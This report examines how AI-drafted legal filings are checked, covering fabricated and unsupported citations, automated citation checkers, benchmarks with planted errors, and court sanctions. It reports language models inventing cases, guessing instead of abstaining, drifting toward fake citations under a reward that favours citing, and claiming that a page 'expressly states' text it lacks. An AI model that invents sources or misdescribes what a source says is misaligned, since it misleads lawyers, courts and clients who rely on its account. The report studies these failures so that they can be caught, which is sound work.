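# Human Review of AI-Assisted Legal Content: What Oversight Requires Beyond Automated Source Checks

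## Legal sources, AI drafting and the checks in use

AI-assisted legal content is any legal text that an AI system drafted, summarised, edited or checked, in whole or in part. It includes court filings, letters of advice, contracts, court orders and free guides for people without a lawyer. Such text is already common in the courts. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a study of 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in US federal civil cases. In that study, text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. In a survey of US federal judges, more than 60% of the 112 who answered used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

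The best-known error in AI-assisted legal content is the citation of a court case that does not exist. Software can find many such citations by looking each one up. A text that passes this check can still be wrong about the law or unsuited to the client's situation, so courts and professional bodies also ask for human review. In a substantive review, a competent person reads the sources, tests the reasoning against the facts, looks for omissions, and can change or reject the text.

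### How a legal text relies on its sources

A statement of law gets its authority in court only from the source that supports it. In common-law countries such as the United States, England, Canada and Australia, the two main kinds of source are statutes, which a legislature passes, and precedents, which are earlier court decisions.

In an invented example, a tenant has moved out, the landlord has kept the deposit for two months, and the tenant's lawyer asks an AI system to draft a claim. In one sentence of the draft, the system writes that a landlord who misses the statute's thirty-day deadline "forfeits any claim to the deposit", and cites page 345 of an appeal decision, *Harlow v. Pike*.

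The sentence is the proposition, the statement the lawyer cites the source to support. The page number is the pincite, which directs the reader to the passage. Because the draft uses quotation marks, the reader expects to find those exact words there. If *Harlow* comes from the appeal court of the state where the tenant is suing, it is binding authority and the trial judge must follow it. A decision from a neighbouring state is only persuasive authority, which the judge may adopt or ignore.

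Only the holding of a judgment can be binding. The holding is the point of law that the court had to decide to reach its result. A sentence copied word for word from a judgment may instead come from a passing remark, a dissent, or the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject.

A decision can also stop being good law because a higher court overrules it or a legislature rewrites the statute it interpreted. If that happened to *Harlow*, the case would still be in the law reports, and the quoted words would still be on page 345. Lawyers check for such changes with a citator, a service that lists how later decisions treated each case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that commercial citators require a paid research subscription. The Free Law Project, the US non-profit that published the guide, is still testing a free citator.

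Errors occur at each of these points. A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the proposition. An omission is a controlling source, exception or material fact that is missing from the text but should be there. Recent disciplinary cases tend to involve both fabricated and unsupported citations. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing litigants before it for two years, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026). Her AI-drafted submissions cited invented cases, invented paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer over a brief with four invented cases, and she had also misrepresented the legal significance of seven real ones,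 according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026).

### How a language model produces a citation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its training material includes many judgments and articles about them, from which it learns that a citation consists of two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page and a year, as in the real citation *Bowers v. Hardwick*, 478 U.S. 186 (1986). A model working without a database generates a string that fits this pattern rather than looking the case up. For a famous case the string will often be correct, because it appears many times in the training text. For an obscure case, or a point on which no case exists, the same process can produce a false citation that looks just as convincing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris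 who collects court decisions on such errors, told the news agency AFP that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a reward that favoured producing citations. Matches to the citation pattern rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. On one set of 84 test items, the researchers extracted twelve case names, and all twelve passed a check of their structure. A lawyer reading quickly could take one of them, *Bowers v. Hardy*, for the real *Bowers*, and only a search in a case database would show whether such a case exists.

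Language models may also answer when they should abstain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, draws on work by Kalai and colleagues, who trace invented answers to training and tests that reward a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Demir tested this tendency on 5,314 passages from US judgments. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings the citing court had attributed to that case. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most of the six are inexpensive models, and they ran at low reasoning settings, so the figures probably don't represent how flagship models would perform. They do show that a model may supply the nearest available authority when the right one is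 missing.

Retrieval is the usual way to reduce fabrication. The software searches a collection of real documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The model can then copy citations from documents that exist, but retrieval does not ensure that those documents support the text. The search may return a case on a related but different point, or one that a higher court has since overruled. Even with the right case in its input, the model still composes each sentence by prediction and may produce a sentence that the passage does not fully support.

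In the most widely cited measurement, a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that Demir summarises, commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An earlier study had put the rate for general-purpose models at 58% or more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17% to 33% range in June 2026, but its source is the same article, so the figures describe products from 2025 or before and may not apply to those on sale now. Evidence on current tools is thinner and comes from individual cases. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court in New York dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a leading legal research service, without confirming them.

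### Four different acts

The tenant's claim shows why it helps to distinguish between "check", "verify", "review" and "oversee", which people use more or less interchangeably when they talk about AI output.

Checking a source means finding out whether *Harlow v. Pike* exists, whether the reference gives the right name, and whether page 345 contains the words "forfeits any claim to the deposit". A program with access to the law reports could confirm all three, because none of these checks requires an understanding of landlord and tenant law.

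Somebody has to read *Harlow* to verify the claim. The landlord in that case had kept the deposit in bad faith, and the court held that a landlord who does so forfeits it. The draft cites a real case and quotes it exactly, but the case does not support its claim. The draft omits the bad-faith condition and applies the rule to every landlord who returns a deposit late, including one who simply forgot.

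To review the document, the reviewer reads the whole draft alongside the client's file. The reviewer also reads the statute and finds that the thirty days begin only once the tenant has supplied a forwarding address, which this tenant never did. The draft does not mention this requirement, so none of its citations is wrong about it. Williams observes more generally that an output contains no indication of what it omits. The reviewer may repair the argument, replace it or tell the client not to sue yet.

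Overseeing the process means managing how the firm handles all its AI drafts. A partner requires a named lawyer to read every case cited in an AI-drafted claim before it goes out, allows the hours for that reading, and keeps track of the errors found. If the same tool omits a condition like "in bad faith" from three drafts in a row, the partner can withdraw the tool. Even with all of this on paper, a tired associate may miss the forwarding address, and a careful lawyer may catch everything at a firm that has no such arrangements.

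One of the sanctions cases reported in The Straits Times illustrates this difference. A law clerk in Louisiana checked the first draft of a motion and caught invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

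Hicks draws a similar division by matching each kind of error with the check that catches it. A lookup tool catches fake citations, while finding a misstated one requires a careful reading of the case. Hicks recommends a citator for decisions that a court has overturned or set aside. Spotting an unnecessary concession, or a strong argument that the draft has dropped, takes "a lawyer who knows the client and the case". The citator check is partly automated and partly human, since the tool can flag that a later court criticised *Harlow*, but a reader still has to work out whether the criticism concerned the point about deposits. Hicks's list covers individual briefs, so it does not include oversight of the process.

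### How many cases have reached the courts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the standard count of AI errors in litigation, records decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material made up by generative AI. It excludes cases where only an opponent alleged this, apart from a few that Charlotin describes as judgment calls. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 on 19 October, when Demir consulted it. That is an increase of nearly five a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions found late. Of the 2,203 cases, 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933, about 42%, a party cited a real authority for a proposition that the authority does not support. The highest published figure is "over 2293", from Williams, who gives no date for it. It presumably comes from after 19 October, since the list keeps growing.

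These numbers show that the problem is large and that courts keep encountering it. They cannot be converted into an error rate, because no court records how many filings are AI-assisted or how many citations those filings contain. The count of errors is also incomplete. Because the database is partly crowd-sourced, an error is listed only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the court writes about it, and somebody then passes the decision on. Of the 1,600 cases in the database in June, The Straits Times attributed 1,116 to the United States and 59 to Britain. That gap may reflect where courts publish and where contributors look as much as how lawyers behave. Growth over time is just as hard to interpret, since the count would rise if AI use increased or if judges became more suspicious.

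The totals also depend on what counts as an entry. Charlotin records *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, as one entry containing ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 British entries in October 2026 by including suspected and disputed incidents. Lee classes 64% of them as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures do not establish how the groups' error rates compare.

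Experiments can measure how often models invent citations, because the researchers know how many citations each model produced. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section they cited from memory against the statute book. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Weaker models accounted for most of the 19,815 invented citations. However, numbered sections of national statutes may be an easy case. The trend is less clear for US-style citations. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall.

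Citations to real sources that do not support the claim appear much harder to eliminate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions from 15 models. Of these, only 1.6% cited provisions that did not exist, but another 45.2% cited real provisions that did not support the claim. An AI judge classified the citations, and a three-person legal team that verified a sample agreed with 91% of its flags for wrong or invented citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. A program that checked only whether the provisions existed would have passed more than 98% of the citations, although just over half were correct.

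## What an automated source check establishes

Before filing a draft, lawyers can now run it through software that checks its citations. Most of these products follow some or all of the same steps: finding the citations, looking each one up in a database, comparing the case name with the reference, comparing quotations with the judgment, estimating whether the judgment supports the sentence that cites it, and reporting the results. A "pass" means something different at each step, and some products stop after the name comparison.

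Some steps in an automated source check, such as looking up a volume and page number in a table, follow fixed rules and give the same answer every time they run on the same data. Other steps use a language model to interpret the text. A model can handle questions that no fixed rule covers, but it can also misread a judgment or give a different answer on a second run.

### The steps of a check

A checker must first find each citation in running text and split it into its parts. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), these include the volume (997), the reporter, or series of law reports (F.2d), the first page of the judgment (762) and the pincite, or specific page cited (767). The Free Law Project uses Eyecite, a rule-based program that it built with a Harvard laboratory after analysing more than 50 million citations. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI uses OpenAI's GPT models instead,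 according to LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). Whatever the method, a clean report covers only the citations the software found.

CiteCheck AI then sends the citations to CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database of US judgments. The Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists the possible results. The service may find one matching decision, or several if the reporter's abbreviation is ambiguous, as in "1 H. 150", which could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York. It may recognise the reporter but have no decision at that volume and page. It may also find a string that looks like a citation but names an unknown reporter, such as "33 Umbrella 422". The service looks up only the first 250 citations in a single request and marks the rest as unchecked.

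A pass at this step means the database contains a decision at that volume and page. A "not found" result means the case is either invented or real but missing from the database. The service doesn't look up statutes or law journals, so a checker that relies on it alone would not detect an invented section of a statute.

A reference can also lead to a real case other than the one the text names. One AI-written document cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The checker looks for such mismatches by calculating how similar the two names are. CiteCheck AI requires a similarity of 80%. When Bob Ambrogi of LawSites tested it on one of his own briefs, it rejected a correct citation at 71.7% because he had written "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database had "United States Department of Justice". A lower threshold would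 prevent that false alarm but let more wrong names through. A pass means that the names are similar enough that they very likely refer to the same case.

To check a quotation, the software needs the full text of the judgment. Searching for an exact match is simple, but lawyers often shorten quotations or change words in brackets, so some products use a language model for this check. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* describes RealityCheck, a BriefCatch product with two layers. The first checks volumes, courts and case names against legal databases without AI. The second uses AI to examine quotations and assess whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

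A pass means that the quoted words appear in the judgment. The quotation from the invented *Harlow v. Pike* would therefore pass even though the draft omits the condition of bad faith.

Quotation checks catch errors that a lookup misses. In 2026 a federal judge in Maryland ordered two law partners to explain inaccurate quotations in several briefs, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings, new tech tools aim to keep* (2026). The partners said that their firm had researched the cases in Westlaw and that an AI tool had introduced the errors while editing the briefs. If so, a lookup would probably have found the cases and flagged nothing.

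Estimating whether a source supports a sentence is the hardest step to automate. Clearbrief compares each sentence with its source and scores how similar they are in meaning. A low score suggests that the source may not support the sentence. LawSites reports that Clearbrief uses "classic" rather than generative AI, so the checker cannot introduce invented citations. A pass is still only a software estimate that the source supports the sentence, and it can be wrong. LawSites gives no error rate for the score.

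The final report often summarises these checks with a colour. RealityCheck marks each citation green, yellow or red and explains the mark. CiteCheck AI also uses green for valid citations, but in Ambrogi's test that label depended on the lookup and the name comparison. A lawyer who sees green therefore needs to know which steps the product performed. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, a survey of these products for the ABA Journal, Black also advises lawyers to find out which case law databases a checker relies on.

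### A test of AI checkers on planted errors

Companies describe what their checkers do more often than they publish error rates. Researchers at Princeton University therefore built LePhantomCite, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) released in June 2026, to measure how well AI systems find citation errors (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting became common, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, checked each one against Westlaw, and found that only 42 were correct.

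The resulting 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of these citations have an error. The researchers set aside 390 excerpts for testing. They sorted the errors into five types, based on mistakes that courts had found in real filings. The table gives an example of each type and the recall of two systems, which is the share of errors each one caught.

| Error type | Example | Errors in the full dataset | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
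|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | The researchers changed page 514 to page 511 of the same judgment. | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
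| Verbatim misquote | The researchers changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying defamatory words, which the judgment does not discuss. | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can reveal the first two types. The checker needs the text of the judgment to detect the other three.

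The researchers tested five models as agents, which can take many steps before answering. Each agent could look up citations, search the web, open judgments and search within them. It had up to thirty steps per excerpt and kept a running record of what it had confirmed. The researchers also ran the same models without these tools. GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors without tools and 84.4% with them, the highest recall in the test. In a separate test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 62.8% using the model Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

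Recall does not count false alarms, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of a checker's flags that mark real errors. GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code's precision was 76.1%. At the measured recall and precision, GPT-5 would find about 84 errors in a text with 100 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer checking a single brief may accept GPT-5's extra flags to avoid missing an invented case. A court clerk who screens hundreds of filings may prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms.

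Precision also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, which is probably far more than in a carefully prepared brief. With fewer real errors, a larger share of any checker's flags would be false.

The perfect scores for non-existent citations also warrant caution. The researchers created these errors by combining random numbers with the names of reporters that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". Software can reject such a citation from the reporter's name alone. A language model is more likely to invent a case in a real reporter, where a failed lookup could also mean that the database is incomplete. The planted misquotes, by contrast, were subtle, with only one or two words replaced by synonyms. A quotation that a model invented entirely may be easier for a checker to catch.

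Results were weakest for pincites. Claude Code caught almost none of the wrong pages, and GPT-5 caught about half (margin of error ±16 percentage points). *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) likewise found that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

Automated checking can achieve more than LePhantomCite's scores show. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025. The other four models in the main test were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, and the paper has no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. Some of GPT-5's misses came from the test set-up. It reached the thirty-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Of the missed errors analysed in the paper, 36.7% came from running out of steps and 30.6% from faults such as stopping early or answering in the wrong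 format. More steps and better software could reduce both.

Another test supports the same conclusion. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a New York judgment supported a claim when given its full text. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than the Gemini in the Princeton test, was correct on 97% of the 3,396 claims. This task was easier in one respect, because the model did not have to find the right judgment.

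Real briefs may be harder to check than the benchmark's excerpts, which contain a median of two citations each. The longest brief the Princeton team collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. An agent that runs out of steps on a short excerpt would need a much higher step limit, and more reliable record-keeping, to check a brief of that length.

### Missing cases and missing page numbers

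A checker can compare a citation only with the records it can reach. CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of these used a Westlaw or Lexis identification number rather than a volume and page, and CourtListener may hold the same judgments without recording those numbers.

The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code 10.9%. The weaker models appeared to treat a missing record as proof that the case was invented. Ambrogi had found the same problem in the simpler CiteCheck AI, which gave his real Westlaw-only citations the same message as the cases he had made up.

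The stronger agents searched beyond CourtListener. When it had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations this way and left another 33 undecided. A document that cites a case is only indirect evidence that the case exists, and this evidence will become weaker if invented citations spread through online court records. Claude Code instead searched for the content of the judgment, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right.

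An automated check can't always confirm page numbers, because lawyers cite the pages of the printed reporters and free copies of judgments often leave those numbers out. Of the judgments that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 checked two phrases that a brief attributed to pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It found both phrases in the judgment, but CourtListener's copy had no page markers, so neither GPT-5 nor a more capable model could confirm the pages from that copy. Missing data can't explain all the agents' mistakes on page citations, because GPT-5 caught far more wrong pages than Claude Code even though both could use CourtListener and the web.

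Commercial databases fill many of these gaps, but Liu and colleagues note that they may charge up to $100 for one query and that PACER, the official system for US federal court records, charges by the page. Clearbrief can match Westlaw numbers to judgments in other commercial databases, and users can upload a copy when no match is available. People who rely on free tools have fewer options, and CourtListener also doesn't show whether a judgment is still good law.

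In Canada, by contrast, the free non-profit database CanLII covers the whole country and has generally complete records of judgments since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, Liu and colleagues point out that CanLII does not allow AI agents to search it, so an open-source checker cannot use it either.

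CourtListener had nearly ten million citations when Free Law Project (2024) launched the lookup service, and it now has more than 18 million. The Princeton team found that the demand for checking is growing too. It tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version. The team gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on real filings that had contained invented citations, and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the answers against CourtListener and Westlaw.

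Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only cases that did not exist and names that did not match their references, so the full error rates were probably higher. The results cover one company's free models and do not show how paid legal research tools or more recent models perform.

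The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited in more than 500 other decisions, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases are more likely to be missing from a free database. Someone who uses a newer model may therefore have more citations to check, and more that a free checker cannot resolve, even if a smaller share of all the citations is false.

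### The case for automated checking

Despite these gaps, automated checking is very effective at catching invented citations, the error that made AI-assisted filings notorious. Ambrogi uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, and CiteCheck AI flagged every invented case in about 50 seconds. He then added a couple of invented citations to one of his own briefs, and the software caught them in just over a minute. It applied the same test to every citation it extracted, which a person facing a deadline may fail to do.

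This protection is also cheap. CiteCheck AI gave users five free reports and then charged $25 a month for up to 100. Black lists two other checkers, CaseRead and GroundTruth, that are free, while CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document. A check takes a minute and costs far less than the sanctions that courts now impose. For a person without a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription, a free lookup may be the only practical way to discover that a chatbot has invented a case.

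Checkers can also find mistakes that people made without AI. When the Princeton team examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms, some turned out to be correct. The original briefs contained more than ten errors that their writers had missed. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. Another misquoted a judgment's "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". The researchers had chosen these appeal briefs, all from before 2022, because they expected the citations to be of high quality.

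False alarms take up a lawyer's time, but usually not much for a single brief, because the lawyer only has to open the case and see that it exists. Ambrogi said he would rather have a tool that errs on the side of caution, since its flags on his correct citations pointed to inconsistencies of style. A missed fabrication can lead to a fine or suspension. It also takes up the time of the opposing lawyer and the judge, and one US court called the work of tracing such citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

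Liu and colleagues propose automated screening of court documents at or before filing, so that law clerks spend less time searching for nonexistent cases and more time helping people who represent themselves. BriefCatch already offers RealityCheck to its clients in federal and state courts. A court that adopts such a system would need to handle "not found" results carefully, because a correct citation to a Westlaw-only decision could otherwise count against the person who filed it.

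The companies that sell these products present them as a safeguard for lawyers rather than a replacement, according to The Daily Record. Ambrogi advises lawyers to read every source they cite and use a checker as a final failsafe. A checker is also useful at the start of a review, since removing the invented cases in a minute leaves the lawyer more time to read the real ones.

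## Whether a source supports the statement it is cited for

A source supports a statement if a competent reader of the cited passage would agree that it establishes the statement, with the same conditions and legal weight that the citing text gives the statement. Lawyers call such a citation "on point". More than 900 of the court matters on Charlotin's list involve a real source that fails this test.

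Checking whether a source supports a statement is harder than checking whether the source exists or is quoted accurately, because support depends on interpretation. Two careful lawyers can read the same page and disagree about what it establishes.

### Correct answers and supported answers

A statement can be correct even though its citation does not support it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. They call an answer "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which supports the statement, and "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning and does not. They call an answer with no citation "ungrounded" and treat it as incomplete rather than hallucinated, because it makes no false claim about a source.

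The 17% to 33% hallucination rate for commercial research tools comes from this Stanford-led study, published in a journal in 2025. The researchers put just over 200 legal questions to three tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded answers to 65% of the questions, compared with about 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. These figures are now out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool within weeks of the test.

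The distinction still helps readers interpret product claims. LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations at the time. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a wrong answer that linked to a real case decided by another judge.

Computer scientists also use "grounded" more loosely, to describe an answer that is faithful to whatever documents the software retrieved. If the software retrieves a decision from the wrong state and the model summarises it accurately, the answer is grounded in this sense, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded because the decision does not govern the question.

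### Similarity and support

A source can be topically similar to a statement without supporting it. Two texts are topically similar if they deal with the same subject in similar language, which software can measure by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how close the lists are. For example, "a landlord who returns a deposit late forfeits it" and "a landlord who returns a deposit late does not forfeit it" are almost identical in wording, but a judgment that supports one contradicts the other.

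Westlaw's tool made this kind of mistake in the Stanford test. According to its answer, the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The court held the opposite. Since the answer and the judgment both discuss loans, collateral and returned property, a similarity score would probably not have revealed the error.

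*What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for judges that searches about 4,000 British judgments for sentences similar to the one the judge is writing. In a small test, the developers tried four versions of the search on eight texts, with ten suggestions for each text. They graded every suggestion on whether it offered a real legal analogy, and a legal expert corrected the grades. The suggestions with the highest similarity scores often repeated the judge's own sentence almost word for word and received low grades. The version the expert preferred had a slightly lower average similarity score than the runner-up.

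The developers were looking for useful precedents rather than checking citations, so the test doesn't measure how often citation checkers make errors. It is still a reason to be cautious about similarity scores such as Clearbrief's.

### Hard cases for the definition

Support can be difficult to judge when the cited sentence is a passing remark. Suppose the judgment in the invented case of *Harlow v. Pike*, about a landlord who kept a tenant's deposit in bad faith, contains the sentence "the same rule would presumably apply to business premises". The tenant rented a flat, so the court did not need to decide whether the rule covers business premises. A draft may accurately cite the sentence for the statement that the court "has suggested" such a rule, but not for the statement that the court "held" that the rule applies to business premises.

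A checker has to know a passage's role in the judgment as well as its content. Magesh and colleagues found that research tools confused these roles. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court noted that the company behind the online game Second Life had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool presented the company's position as the court's own.

Dissents cause similar trouble. A judge who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent, which normally appears in the same document and under the same citation as the court's opinion. A lookup and a quotation check would both pass a sentence from the dissent, even if the draft presents it as the court's view. The citation would be proper if the draft said the words came from a dissent.

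Demir and Canbaz included this error in their test on New York judgments by writing some claims that attributed the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse. The seven models classified an average of 86% of these claims correctly, the lowest average for any of the four types of contradiction in the test. Individual models ranged from 77% to 98%.

The models did better with altered conditions, averaging 97% accuracy when the claim changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". That is encouraging for errors like the one in the tenant's draft, which omits the bad-faith condition from the *Harlow* rule. But the altered claims explicitly denied the condition rather than omitting it. Every summary leaves something out, so a checker has to decide whether the missing words change the rule.

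Arguments by analogy are even harder to check. Suppose a customer sues a storage company that kept a deposit, and the customer's lawyer cites *Harlow*. The judgment does not mention storage companies, so a strict checker would report that it does not support the claim. But the lawyer may argue that the reason for the rule, such as how easily a landlord can keep someone else's money, applies equally to storage companies. US lawyers often introduce such a citation with "cf.", meaning "compare". A reviewer then has to judge whether the comparison is persuasive, which no passage in *Harlow* can settle.

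Lawyers can also accept a claim that a benchmark treats as unsupported, because they use background law that the source does not state. One claim in Demir and Canbaz's test described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The judgment gave only the section number of the traffic law that the defendant had violated. Most models marked the claim as supported, and the benchmark counts that as an error because the description does not appear in the judgment. A lawyer who looked up the section might well accept the claim too. The strict rule makes sense for an automated checker, since a flag prompts someone to look up the section, but it counts some reasonable legal readings as mistakes.

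### The right case and the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Bloomberg researcher Apurv Verma tested how well models judge whether a citation supports a legal statement. He used citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs, keeping only those that directly support a statement. This excluded about 30% of each collection, made up of citations that record a case's earlier history or offer a comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well models judge arguments by analogy.

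Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited source. If the citation gave a page number, the model saw only that page or range of pages. It then had to say whether the citation was on point and explain why. Verma altered some of the citations at three levels of difficulty:

- At the easy level, he replaced the case with one from an unrelated document. The models caught 93% to 100% of these errors.
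- At the medium level, he replaced it with another case from the preceding paragraphs, so that the subject was closer. Recall was 74% to 93% on court opinions. He could not run this level on the briefs, because that collection lacks the preceding paragraphs.
- At the hard level, he kept the case and changed only the page. Recall fell to 37% to 61% on court opinions and 52% to 83% on briefs.

He tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Depending on the configuration, they wrongly flagged 4% to 44% of correct citations in court opinions and 5% to 52% in briefs. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged about one in three correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of the correct citations but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages.

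When GPT-5 failed to catch a wrong page number, its explanation was often false too. One passage quoted a securities case, *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, for the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that is not on page 371. In roughly two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there, and a lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

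Many of the altered citations accompanied a direct quotation. In 92% of such cases that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A plain text search of the page could have caught most of these errors without any legal judgment.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page, to accept a citation only if that page supported the specific claim, and not to say text was present unless they could find it. The table gives the results for four of the configurations on court opinions.

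| Model | Wrong pages caught, original prompt | Correct citations flagged, original prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

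With the stricter prompt, every configuration caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall rather than more selective. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, since its false positive rate tripled, but it fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because that model's recall rose by 15 percentage points and its false positive rate by only one.

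Suppose a brief has 60 citations with page numbers, and 5 of them point to the wrong page. At the rates for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and the original prompt, the checker would catch about 3 of the 5 errors and wrongly flag about 7 of the 55 correct citations. About 50 citations would remain unflagged, and 2 of them would be wrong. That is an error rate of 1 in 25, compared with 1 in 12 for the whole brief. A lawyer who read only the 10 or so flagged citations would still file the brief with those 2 errors.

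These errors were artificial, and Verma does not claim that they match the mistakes in real AI drafts. At the hard level, the cited case usually supports the statement but on a different page, so the same error in a real brief might be harmless. Recall was low because the models tended to accept a page if it was about the right subject. This matters mainly because they could, for the same reason, accept a case that never supports the statement.

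A smaller test had more encouraging results. Verma replaced some citations with a case that the original source had criticised or had distinguished (explained why it did not apply). With the original prompt, the models caught 68% to 100% of these substitutions, although each set contained fewer than 40 items.

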